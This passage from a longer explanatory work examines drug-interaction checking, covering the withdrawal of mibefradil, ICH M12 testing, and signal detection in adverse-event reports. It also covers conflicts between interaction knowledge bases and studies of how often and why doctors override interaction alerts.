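Roche launched mibefradil (Posicor), a drug for high blood pressure and angina, in the US in August 1997. The label described its effect on liver enzymes but named only three drugs that could build up to dangerous levels when taken with it. The FDA added two statins in December, after reports of harm. By June 1998, the list of drugs that were potentially dangerous to take with it had grown to more than 25, and Roche withdrew mibefradil. The FDA considered the list too long and varied for ordinary label warnings, and mibefradil had no special benefit to justify the risk (FDA, 1998).

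The drugs on the final list depend on the same liver enzyme as mibefradil, so an editor with a good class rule could have predicted many of the pairs at launch. Software can also store 25 entries far more easily than a doctor can remember them. But pharmacists had already filled dangerous prescriptions involving terfenadine even with the software running.

The December warning also covered the combination of mibefradil, any statin, and either ciclosporin or tacrolimus, which suppress the immune system. FDA (1997) explains that mibefradil raises the levels of both immunosuppressants, which slow the removal of every statin. Pravastatin could therefore build up in a patient who took all three drugs, although mibefradil has no significant direct effect on pravastatin. A table of pairs could list ciclosporin with pravastatin, but it could not show that adding mibefradil increases the danger.

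Even the FDA had trouble stating which drugs patients on mibefradil should avoid. It had to correct its first statement, which readers could take to mean all statins and all immunosuppressants.

### Testing before a drug goes on sale

Companies now look for many of these interactions before they sell a drug. The current standard is M12, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. It took effect in the European Union on 30 November 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024).

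Researchers start in the laboratory by mixing the new drug with human liver enzymes or liver cells to find out which enzymes break it down. They also test whether the drug inhibits the enzymes that process other drugs, or induces them, which makes cells produce more of them. Induction can lower another drug's level until that drug stops working.

For ordinary reversible inhibition, the guideline lets a company rule out a risk if the highest concentration of free drug in the blood is below 2% of the inhibition constant, K. In the exposure formula from the previous section, an I/K of 0.02 would raise exposure to another drug by at most 2%. This cautious limit is useful because concentrations can be higher in the liver than in the blood, but it also produces false alarms. In *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* (2025), an industry group lists overestimated risk among the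 guideline's main challenges.

A negative laboratory result is informative only if the test could have given a positive one, so researchers also test a drug known to induce the enzyme. ICH's *M12 Q&As* (2024) treats a result as negative if the new drug less than doubles the cell's production of mRNA, the genetic message for making the enzyme, and the known inducer raises it at least sixfold. For some enzymes, including CYP2C9, which clears S-warfarin, known inducers usually raise mRNA less than sixfold, so a small response to the new drug may mean only that the test is weak.

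If the laboratory work suggests a risk, the company can run a trial with a probe drug, which the body removes mainly through a single enzyme. Volunteers take the probe alone and then with the new drug, and researchers compare the probe's blood levels. The ceritinib study used warfarin as the probe in this way. The result for one well-chosen probe can help the company predict interactions with many other drugs that the same enzyme removes, including ones it has never tested.

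These methods would very probably catch terfenadine today, because it depends so heavily on CYP3A4. They would also identify mibefradil as an enzyme inhibitor. Sorivudine would be harder to catch, because gut bacteria make the substance that does the damage, and a test on liver enzymes might miss it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* deals mainly with small chemical molecules and covers interactions that involve enzymes or transporters. Two drugs that both act on the heart could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous together.

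### Searching millions of reports

Regulators also collect spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Analysts search these reports for pairs that appear with a particular harm more often than expected, a method called disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example for drugs A and B and an abnormal heart rhythm:

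| Drugs in the report | Reports | Reports of abnormal rhythm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A without B | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| B without A | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| A and B | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The abnormal rhythm appears in 12% of the reports that list both drugs, which is six times the share for A without B and four times the share for B without A. However, two drugs that each raise the risk should produce more reports together even if they do not interact. Analysts therefore calculate an expected share, usually in one of two ways:

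expected share if the extra risks add = p(A) + p(B) − p(neither)

expected share if the risks multiply = p(A) × p(B) ÷ p(neither)

Each p is the share of reports in that row of the table that mention the harm. If the risks add, the expected share is 2% + 3% − 1% = 4%, or eight reports. The database has 24, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 3. If the risks multiply, the expected share is 6%, or 12 reports, and the ratio is 2. The choice between adding and multiplying can decide whether a pair looks suspicious. For example, ten reports of abnormal rhythm would be more than expected if the risks add but fewer than expected if they multiply.

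Small numbers can also produce very high ratios. Suppose only three reports list both drugs, and one of them mentions the abnormal rhythm. If the two drugs' risks simply add, the expected number is 0.12, so that single report gives a ratio of 8.3. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number, which lowers the ratio to 2.4. The problem gets worse with larger sets of drugs. If a third drug appears in 4% of the 200 reports on A and B, analysts have only eight reports on all three.

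Confounding is a more serious problem, because a larger database does not remove it. As in the triple whammy studies, an illness may cause the harm that the analyst blames on the drugs. A third medicine the patient is taking may also be the cause. In *Torsade de pointes and systemic azole antifungal agents*, an analysis of reports to the World Health Organization, most patients who developed torsades on one of these antifungals were also taking other suspected or interacting drugs.

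Reporting habits distort the figures as well. After a warning letter about terfenadine and ketoconazole, doctors would be more likely to report an abnormal rhythm in a patient taking both, so the pair would look more dangerous even if the risk hadn't changed. Few people will report an interaction that nobody suspects, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a pair is safe. Researchers also can't calculate the true risk from the database, because it doesn't record how many people took the drugs.

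The best-known dataset of this kind is TWOSIDES, which Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2012. They used the FDA's reports and tried to reduce confounding by comparing the reports on each pair with reports on patients who had similar illnesses and took similar other drugs. They left out harms that they could clearly attribute to one of the drugs alone. TWOSIDES contains 868,221 statistical associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 kinds of harm. That averages about 15 harms per pair, which seems too many for most to be real and important interactions. The dataset is therefore better as a source of leads than as a list of hazards, although AI researchers have used it to train models.

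### Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole

Lorberbaum, Tatonetti and colleagues searched 1.8 million reports for pairs of drugs that might lengthen the QT interval. Their leading candidate, which has had unusually thorough follow-up, was ceftriaxone, a common hospital antibiotic, with lansoprazole, an acid-reducing proton pump inhibitor. There was no obvious reason to expect the two drugs to be dangerous together.

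They then looked for the effect in the records of 380,000 patients at one medical centre. According to *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, the QTc was on average 12 milliseconds longer in men who took both drugs than in men who took only one, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. Other proton pump inhibitors did not show this interaction with ceftriaxone. The average change is small compared with that of the terfenadine patient, whose QTc was more than 200 milliseconds above the normal limit, but an average can hide larger changes in a few people.

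In laboratory experiments on cells, the two drugs together blocked hERG, the potassium channel that many QT-lengthening drugs affect. Cefuroxime, a similar antibiotic that had raised no suspicion in the reports, did not produce the effect with lansoprazole. These results make the interaction much more believable because patients' illnesses can't confound an experiment on cells, but they can't show how many patients come to harm.

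*Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* reports on a cohort of 31,152 hospital patients who took ceftriaxone and a proton pump inhibitor. After adjustment, the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest was 1.7 percentage points higher with lansoprazole than with the other proton pump inhibitors, and the risk of dying in hospital was 7.4 points higher. If lansoprazole caused the whole difference, there would be about one extra death for every 14 patients who took it with ceftriaxone.

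That is a surprisingly large effect for two widely used drugs. The increase in deaths was more than four times the increase in recorded heart problems, so the proposed mechanism explains most of the deaths only if hospitals failed to record many fatal heart rhythms. Perhaps the patients on lansoprazole were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. For example, lansoprazole comes as a dissolving tablet, which doctors may prefer for patients too ill to swallow. The study supports the suspicion that the pair is harmful, but its estimate of deaths is probably too high.

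Later work adds little evidence about the size of the danger. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* describes patients who died suddenly while taking both drugs, but a case series has no comparison group, and its authors already knew of the suspected interaction. The paper also gives the earlier QTc finding as 0.12 milliseconds, when the cohort paper reported 12 milliseconds. An editor who relied on the smaller figure might dismiss the interaction as trivial.

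*Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found few cardiac arrests and other emergencies after ceftriaxone, and a similar rate with related antibiotics. But the patients on a proton pump inhibitor took pantoprazole, so the study could not test the danger with lansoprazole. It found no significant QTc difference, which fits earlier evidence that other proton pump inhibitors lack the interaction. A doctor starting ceftriaxone can usually switch the patient from lansoprazole to another proton pump inhibitor, so it is reasonable to avoid the pair even while the size of the risk is uncertain.

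## Comparisons of knowledge bases and expert lists

An editor has to decide whether evidence like that on ceftriaxone and lansoprazole justifies a row in the table and what grade the row should have. Editors at different publishers make very different decisions, so the warnings a doctor sees depend partly on which table the hospital bought.

### How editors build the tables

Kuperman, Reichley and Bailey (2006) explain in *Using Commercial Knowledge Bases for Clinical Decision Support* that most healthcare organisations lack the expertise or resources to turn medical knowledge into rules a computer can apply, which is often the slowest step in building decision support. In the United States, commercial publishers therefore write nearly all the drug interaction tables, and each judges interactions by its own method. The French medicines agency publishes an official list, the *Thesaurus*, and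 professional bodies maintain the *British National Formulary* (BNF).

The editors have a large literature to review. The web standards body W3C (2019) counted just over 6,000 papers indexed under drug interactions in 2000 and more than 9,000 in 2018, or about 25 a day. Much of this evidence would look weak in other areas of medicine. According to Scheife, Hines and colleagues (2015), in *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence*, the evidence that two drugs interact often consists of case reports, reviews of old records and extrapolation from laboratory work. Better evidence is sometimes impossible to get. For example, a trial of sorivudine with fluorouracil would be unethical. SFINX, a Swedish and Finnish database, has a special evidence grade for dangerous interactions that clinical studies have not documented and probably never will.

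Scheife's panel recommended judging a single case report with the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, a list of ten questions. They cover whether the timing fits, whether the harm faded when the patient stopped the drug, whether it came back when the patient resumed it, and whether something else could explain it. The first terfenadine case would score well on recovery but less well on alternative explanations, because the patient was taking four medicines.

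The editor then grades the pair, but publishers' severity scales measure different things. The BNF grades how bad the harm could be, while the *Thesaurus* grades the action the doctor should take, from "take into consideration" up to "contraindicated". Micromedex, a commercial US product, mixes the two, with "contraindicated" at the top and "major", for possibly life-threatening harm, below it. Kontsioti and colleagues found that 65% of the BNF's pairs had a severity of "unknown", which the BNF uses for predicted interactions with too little evidence to guess the outcome. Evidence grades are also often low or missing. Micromedex classed only 9% of its pairs as established by controlled studies, and the BNF gave no evidence grade to about 69% of its pairs.

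Even "contraindicated" is less definite than it sounds. In *Recommendations for Selecting Drug-Drug Interactions for Clinical Decision Support*, Tilson, Hines and colleagues (2016) recommend reserving the word for drug pairs that no patient should ever take together, which they think are few. Many checkers treat sildenafil (for erectile dysfunction) and nitrates (for angina) as contraindicated because the sildenafil label does. Yet a doctor may consider giving nitroglycerine, a nitrate, 24 hours after a dose of sildenafil.

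Entries also need revision. In 2019 the *Thesaurus* gave its lowest grade to the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol, while the BNF rated it severe. The 2020 edition of the *Thesaurus* raised the grade to "not recommended". Removing a wrong entry seems to be harder than upgrading a valid one. Scheife and colleagues warn that errors from a mistaken case report are very difficult to correct once they are in drug labels and reference works. Entries can also remain after a drug is withdrawn. In 2014 DrugBank, a research database, still listed an interaction with terfenadine, which had left the US market in 1998.

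Fear of being sued gives publishers another reason to keep a doubtful entry. If a publisher leaves out a pair and a patient dies after taking the two drugs together, the family's lawyer can point to the missing entry. An unnecessary entry wastes a few seconds for each of thousands of doctors, and if one of them later misses an important alert, nobody is likely to blame the publisher. Tilson and colleagues write that the threat of liability "often dominates the decision to list a drug pair", even when the interaction isn't plausible. Their panel of 20 included employees of four publishers, so the claim comes partly from insiders, but it is an opinion, and the panel did not estimate how many entries exist for this reason.

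### How much the tables agree

Fung and colleagues (2017) made the largest comparison, matching three commercial US products at the level of individual medicines, such as a particular tablet strength. Kontsioti's group compared the British BNF, the French *Thesaurus* and the American Micromedex by ingredient. They extracted the BNF and Micromedex tables in 2018, used the September 2019 edition of the *Thesaurus*, and expanded its drug classes into individual drugs.

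A smaller study, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), examined 130 real outpatient prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Each included an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting, such as warfarin), and the patients took an average of nine drugs each. The researchers checked every prescription with the commercial databases Micromedex and Lexicomp and the free website Drugs.com, and recorded all the interactions, including those that did not involve the anticoagulant.

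| Comparison | Distinct pairs | In one source only | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues, medicines | 8.6 million | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, ingredients | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
| The same, ingredients in all three sources | 44,719 | 56% | 16% |
| Shareef and colleagues, pairs on real prescriptions | 1,143 | 70% | 9% |

The first two rows exaggerate how much editors disagree. Micromedex listed interactions for 1,967 ingredients, about twice as many as either of the others, mainly because the BNF and the *Thesaurus* include only medicines licensed in their own countries. A drug may be missing from the French list because it isn't sold in France, not because French experts think it safe. When Kontsioti's group kept only the 690 ingredients that appeared in all three sources, the share of listed pairs found in all three rose from 6% to 16%.

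Differences in size also limit the overlap. Even if the British table included every French pair and the American table included every British pair, only 58% of all the pairs would be in all three, because the French table is much smaller than the American one.

Counting products instead of ingredients can distort the result further. If one ingredient comes in 10 products and another in 20, one disagreement about the two ingredients becomes 200 disagreements about pairs of products. Agreements multiply in the same way, so the overall percentage depends heavily on the ingredients that come in the most products.

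Comparisons can also go wrong when drug names don't match. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, compared DrugBank with NDF-RT, a public table from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had to drop 1,379 of NDF-RT's 10,831 pairs because 38 drugs had no match in the RxNorm catalogue. Many of these drugs were vaccines that RxNorm had recently removed. If researchers keep such pairs without matching the names, each one looks like a disagreement.

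But most of the disagreement is real. Even for shared ingredients, more than half the pairs were in only one source. Shareef's group looked only at drugs that doctors had prescribed together, so obscure products can't explain much of their result. Peters and colleagues also tried their two tables on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area, which included 35.5 million pairs of drugs. NDF-RT flagged about 808,000 of them and DrugBank 1.17 million, but only 383,000 were flagged by both. A patient who switched between apps that used different tables could see mostly different warnings.

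The comparison of shared ingredients also complicates the theory that lawsuits explain long lists. If liability were the main cause, Micromedex, the commercial table, should have had more unique pairs than the BNF, but 34% of pairs appeared only in the BNF and 13% only in Micromedex. Micromedex's caution may instead appear in its severity grades. It put 72% of all its pairs in its top two categories, while the BNF rated 25% of its pairs severe.

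Shareef's group found something similar. Micromedex listed the fewest pairs of the three sources, but of the 107 pairs that all three listed, it rated 61% as major, compared with 22% for Drugs.com and 16% for Lexicomp. Micromedex rated the combination of the blood thinner apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com rated it as moderate, and Lexicomp rated it as minor. A hospital that interrupts doctors only for major interactions would therefore warn about this pair if it used Micromedex but not if it used Lexicomp.

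All three sources gave the same severity rating to 39 of the 107 pairs, or 36%. That is not much better than the roughly 21% expected if each had assigned its own mix of ratings at random. Their advice also conflicted. For the heart drug amiodarone with clopidogrel, which prevents clots, Micromedex advised avoiding the pair, Drugs.com advised monitoring, and Lexicomp advised no action.

Some of the conflict over advice comes from the study's categories. The researchers counted Lexicomp's phrase "therapy modification" as advice to avoid or replace a drug. For digoxin with amiodarone, the other two sources advised a lower dose, which is also a way to modify therapy. All three sources may have meant the same thing, but the researchers put Lexicomp's advice in a different category.

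Fung and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that their three products covered the most dangerous pairs well and agreed on severity more often than they disagreed. Kontsioti's results partly support this, because pairs with a high grade in one source were generally more likely to appear in another. Nearly half of the pairs that the BNF rated severe were also in Micromedex's top two grades, but only 19% were in the top two grades of the French *Thesaurus*. The sources disagreed, for example, about a diuretic with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, the pair at the centre of the dispute over the triple whammy. For thiazide-type diuretics, the BNF rated the pair severe and Micromedex rated it major, but the *Thesaurus* advised only precautions. The studies of kidney injury also conflict, so editors could reasonably differ on this pair.

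### The high-priority and low-priority lists

In the United States, the federal office for health IT commissioned a panel to agree on the most important drug interactions. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) summarises the work, first published in 2012. The panel drew on pharmacists, doctors, and developers of record systems and knowledge bases. It considered each interaction's potential harm, the patients most at risk, whether doctors had a safer alternative, and the interaction's severity rating in existing knowledge bases. The panel settled on 15 interactions and recommended that every electronic record system warn about them.

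Most of the 15 cover whole groups of drugs. One combines monoamine oxidase inhibitors with amphetamines and related stimulants, and another combines the statins simvastatin and lovastatin with HIV protease inhibitors. When Peters and colleagues wrote out the individual pairs, they got 360, involving 86 drugs. That is less than 1% of the number in any of the three tables Kontsioti's group compared.

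A second panel looked for warnings that need not interrupt anyone. It started with 4,077 drug pairs that had produced 158,794 alerts in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013), in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive*, report that the panel chose 33 interactions, all between classes of drugs. These accounted for 36% of the interactions displayed at one institution, so showing them without interrupting could remove a large share of its interruptions. But alerts came to the panel's attention partly because doctors often overrode them, and doctors can just as easily override useful warnings. The list's safety therefore depends on the experts' judgement, and the panel did not track whether patients came to harm without the interruptions.

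Neither list became a maintained national standard. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, expected that the next stage of the federal incentive programme might require a nationally endorsed list. The current certification criterion requires an interaction check but does not prescribe a list. The low-priority panel suggested a consortium to keep its list up to date. Tilson and colleagues later proposed a permanent national panel with public funding, yearly updates and a way for any clinician to request that a pair be added or downgraded. They expected the main obstacle to be securing funding every year.

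Without such a body, researchers and hospitals have kept making their own lists. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* drew on earlier expert lists, including an American one of 25 interactions, because no generally accepted list existed. Dutch intensive-care units later tested a list made for their own patients.

### Why agreement cannot show which table is right

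The high-priority list did become a common standard for comparing knowledge bases. Peters and colleagues found that NDF-RT contained 58% of the list's 360 pairs and DrugBank 59%, and that 24% of the pairs were in neither. Multum, a commercial table that they tested through Drugs.com, contained 91%. NDF-RT's low coverage is worrying because medication apps used NDF-RT to check people's drug lists. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped supplying its interaction data in November 2014.

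A missing pair is not always a mistake, however. One of the 15 entries warns against combining irinotecan, a cancer drug, with inhibitors of the enzyme CYP3A4. Peters and colleagues expanded this entry into 23 drug pairs, and NDF-RT had only one of them. The 23 include pairs with ketoconazole and fluconazole, two antifungals that inhibit the enzyme to very different degrees. Scheife and colleagues report that ketoconazole raises total exposure to the sleeping pill triazolam 22-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for fluconazole. An editor might sensibly give irinotecan a strong warning with ketoconazole and a weaker one, or none, with fluconazole.

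Comparing a table with the panel's list also reveals only the interactions the table misses, not its false alarms. A table that listed every possible pair of drugs would score 100%, but its warnings would be useless. The panel looked at how existing knowledge bases graded the candidate interactions, so a good score partly reflects agreement with older tables.

Agreement between three sources has the same weakness, since all three may have relied on one mistaken case report. A drug pair listed in only one source may be a false alarm, or it may be a real danger that that source's editor was the first to notice. In *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, Daniel Malone, who studies these reference works, says of such comparisons that "there is no gold standard".

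Only information about patients could show which table is right, and Shareef's group did not check whether any of the 130 patients bled or were otherwise harmed. The Dublin study described earlier compared grades with harm and found that the label "severe" did not predict admissions for drug reactions. Researchers could repeat that test with several tables on the same patients to see which table's grades best predict harm.

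### What a pair of names leaves out

Two editors can also disagree because they have different patients in mind. Scheife and colleagues report that taking anti-inflammatory painkillers with SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, causes about one extra case of upper-gut bleeding for every 179 people treated who are at high risk, such as older people or those who have bled before. For people at low risk, the figure is one in 645, but a table that grades drug pairs has to give both groups the same grade.

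Details of the order can matter just as much. Tilson and colleagues describe several that could make a warning unnecessary:

- **Dose and duration:** a few doses of an anti-inflammatory painkiller are unlikely to raise blood pressure much in someone taking an ACE inhibitor.
- **Timing:** iron tablets block the absorption of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, but patients can often avoid this by taking the antibiotic at least two hours before the iron or four to six hours after it.
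- **Route:** an injection of ciprofloxacin avoids the problem with iron altogether.
- **Order of starting:** adding amiodarone to a settled dose of warfarin needs careful monitoring. A patient already on amiodarone is at less risk when starting warfarin, because the doctor adjusts the new drug to blood tests from the beginning.

An ACE inhibitor taken with a potassium-sparing diuretic is more likely to cause dangerously high potassium if the patient has poor kidney function, diabetes or an already high potassium level.

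Clinicians already use many of these details. In the interviews for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, they took alerts more seriously when the dose was high, when the patient took the drugs regularly, or when the drug was injected. One dismissed the risk from an inhaled drug as "just theoretical" because the body absorbs so little. That may be right for salbutamol, the asthma drug the clinician had in mind, but it would be dangerous to assume it of all inhaled drugs. A checker that ignored them all would miss that inhaled fluticasone, a steroid for asthma, can suppress the adrenal glands when a patient also takes a CYP3A4 inhibitor.

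For the *Criteria* paper, an expert panel used the results of a literature review to consider which facts should decide whether an interaction is high priority. The panel judged the combination of patient and drug characteristics by far the most important criterion. It rejected the idea that an interaction matters less because doctors can manage it by monitoring the patient.

*Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* describes rules of this kind for eight interactions. One covers taking the antidepressant citalopram with another drug that lengthens the QT interval. It uses the dose of citalopram and whether the patient is a woman, is 68 or older, or has low potassium, an already long QT interval, heart failure, sepsis or a past heart attack. It can also account for a third drug by checking for a loop diuretic, which can lower potassium.

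Another rule covers clonidine, a blood pressure drug, taken with a beta-blocker. It checks whether the patient is coming off clonidine, because stopping it suddenly can make blood pressure soar, and some beta-blockers make this worse. A checker that runs only when a doctor orders a new drug could warn about this pair when treatment starts but not when the patient stops clonidine.

Such rules are hard to write for a whole table. Tilson and colleagues say that for most interactions, nobody knows which factors raise or lower the risk. They want this stated in the alert, and they advise hospitals to check that patients remain safe after any change that suppresses warnings.

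## What alert logs and chart reviews show about overrides

Hospitals have logged millions of doctors' responses to interaction alerts. Researchers use these logs to calculate how often doctors override alerts. The researchers also read samples of patients' charts to find out whether the overrides were justified and whether anyone came to harm.

### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to interaction alerts. The estimated average override rate was 79.8% (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Only five studies looked at what happened to patients.

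An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average override rate of 90% (85% to 95%). The gap between the two averages isn't surprising, because the studies differ so much that the result depends on which ones the reviewers include. The 2024 paper reports an I² of 100%, which means nearly all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Neither average is therefore a good guide to the override rate at a particular hospital.

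The largest hospitals can also dominate the figures. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US organisations in 2016. Doctors overrode 91% of them, but one organisation produced 46% of the alerts. Override rates at the ten organisations ranged from 65% to 95%, with a simple average of 87%.

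Hospitals also count different things. A hospital that uses hard stops for its most dangerous pairs leaves those pairs out of its override rate. A repeated alert counts each time staff override it. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, studied alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston before and after it replaced its record system. The new system logged 4,566 overridden interaction alerts in three months, but these came from only 1,390 distinct warnings about particular patients, so staff overrode each warning about three times on average.

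### What the override rate mixes together

An override rate of 80% or 90% might suggest that doctors are careless or that the alerts are useless. It can't establish either, because the log counts very different decisions as overrides. A doctor may reject a false alert, dismiss a repeat, accept a real risk and arrange to monitor the patient, or miss a real danger. Here are two invented hospitals with 1,000 alerts each:

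| What happened | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrode a false alert | 600 | 500 |
| Doctor overrode a repeat | 200 | 150 |
| Doctor accepted a real risk and monitored the patient | 90 | 150 |
| Doctor missed a real danger | 10 | 100 |
| Doctor changed the order | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

The two hospitals have the same override rate, but doctors at Hospital B missed ten times as many hazards. Hospital B also has the more accurate checker. If every changed order was a response to a real hazard, 350 of Hospital B's alerts pointed to one, compared with 200 of Hospital A's. On that assumption, doctors missed 29% of the hazards flagged at Hospital B and 5% of those flagged at Hospital A.

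A lower override rate doesn't necessarily mean patients are safer, either. If Hospital A switched off its 600 false alerts, its override rate would fall to 75%, but its doctors would still miss the same ten dangers. Approval rates for AI agents' actions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Doctors sometimes override an alert they agree with. A doctor replacing one drug with another may have to override an alert because the old order is still active. In Wright's data, doctors overrode nearly 12,000 alerts while giving a reason that agreed with the warning, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug".

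### How many alerts call for action

Measuring a checker's positive predictive value requires examining each alert alongside the patient's record. In *Comparative evaluation of three clinical decision support systems*, Fritz, Ceschi and colleagues (2012) did this for three checkers, using the drugs of 100 patients at University Hospital Zurich, who took a median of eight drugs. Clinical pharmacologists discussed the alerts and classed an alert as relevant if they thought the patient's treatment had to change. They found 33 relevant interactions.

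| Checker | Alerts | Relevant alerts | Positive predictive value | Share of the 33 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmavista | 53 | 3 | 5.7% | 9% |
| DrugReax | 362 | 29 | 8.0% | 88% |
| TheraOpt | 328 | 25 | 7.6% | 76% |

A doctor who agreed with the pharmacologists every time would have overridden 92% of DrugReax's alerts. We should therefore expect careful doctors using checkers like these to have high override rates. The predictive values are also close to the proportion of alerts that justified prompt action in the primary care study described earlier, which was one in eleven.

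Many of the irrelevant alerts were for real interactions that the doctors already had under control. For example, five "severe" warnings concerned ciclosporin, but blood tests showed the patients' levels were in the right range. Other alerts were for patients taking several potassium-raising drugs, but their potassium was normal and stable.

An alert that justified only an extra blood test did not count as relevant, so doctors might have found more than 8% of the alerts useful. The last column probably overstates how well the two better checkers did, because the pharmacologists could have missed hazards that none of the software flagged. Pharmavista did badly in part because it could not analyse more than eight drugs at once.

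The pharmacologists passed on the 33 relevant warnings themselves, usually in person or by phone. Doctors changed the prescription in 19 cases (58%), so they don't always follow warnings even when experts select and explain each one.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who later reviewed overridden alerts recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Some alerts in the other 96.8% may still have been valid. The researchers point out that a doctor may override an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing before the pharmacist reviews the case.

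*QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) covers 154 patients at Geneva University Hospitals whose doctors had overridden a warning about the QT interval. The checker scores each drug from 0 to 3 for its effect on the QT interval, adds up the scores, and interrupts the doctor if the total is 4 or more. This method can catch some dangers that a table of drug pairs would miss. For example, three drugs with scores of 1, 1 and 2 trigger an alert together, although no two of them would.

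However, the software also counted drugs that patients were allowed to take only when needed, such as pills for nausea. Three-quarters of the patients had an as-needed drug that added to their score, but fewer than a third had taken one in the previous 24 hours. If the software had not counted as-needed drugs, 47% of the alerts would not have appeared.

### How reviewers judge an override

In a typical chart review, a group of doctors and pharmacists agrees on written criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers then apply the criteria to a sample of cases and settle their disagreements by discussion. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) examined 23 studies of overrides, covering interaction alerts and other drug alerts. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is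 chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The share of interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides judged inappropriate. Hospitals differ in their alerts and their doctors, but the criteria reviewers use also affect the results. Two of the studies in Poly's review, by overlapping research teams, covered outpatient alerts from 2009 to 2011, and both reported that doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of those overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other.

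The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), in which Slight, Seger and colleagues examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at 36 Boston-area primary care practices. The results may not apply to prescribers who override fewer alerts.

The reviewers first sorted the 496 overrides, mainly by the drugs involved. They counted every override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain harms, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or a sharp fall in blood pressure. One such combination was sildenafil with tamsulosin, a prostate drug that can also lower blood pressure. They read the charts only for the 338 overrides that passed this stage.

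Like a table of drug pairs, this method can classify a decision as wrong without taking the patient into account. The panel also relied partly on Micromedex, Drugs.com and other references, which often conflict. Slight and colleagues concluded that doctors were overriding alerts about combinations likely to cause serious injury, but they did not check whether any of the patients were injured.

### The reasons doctors give

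Wright's group sorted two million of the reasons that doctors had picked from override menus into categories:

| Reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 5% |
| Reason unrelated to drug interactions | 4% |
| All others | 7% |

"Will monitor" is a common reason for overriding alerts elsewhere too. It made up 33% of the reasons doctors gave at a Saudi hospital where they overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

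The menu of override reasons strongly influences these figures. In Wright's study, half of the sites offered no version of "will monitor", and menus ranged from three to 100 choices. One site that required a reason for every override supplied two-thirds of the responses, so the table mostly shows how doctors there used its 16-item menu. The largest category also includes phrases such as "Interaction noted", which don't commit the doctor to any action.

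Some doctors clearly picked a reason just to get past the screen. Nearly 85,000 responses, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with interactions. Doctors could pick them because many hospitals used one menu for every kind of drug alert. Typed explanations aren't necessarily better. Wright's group cites earlier studies in which doctors who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters.

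Other responses passed the decision to someone else, for example "defer to pharmacist". The system may not notify the pharmacist, so each person may believe the other is dealing with the risk.

### Whether the promised monitoring happened

Slight's group checked whether prescribers did the monitoring they had promised when overriding alerts. In 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The monitoring was documented in the chart in only 43 of these cases (35.5%).

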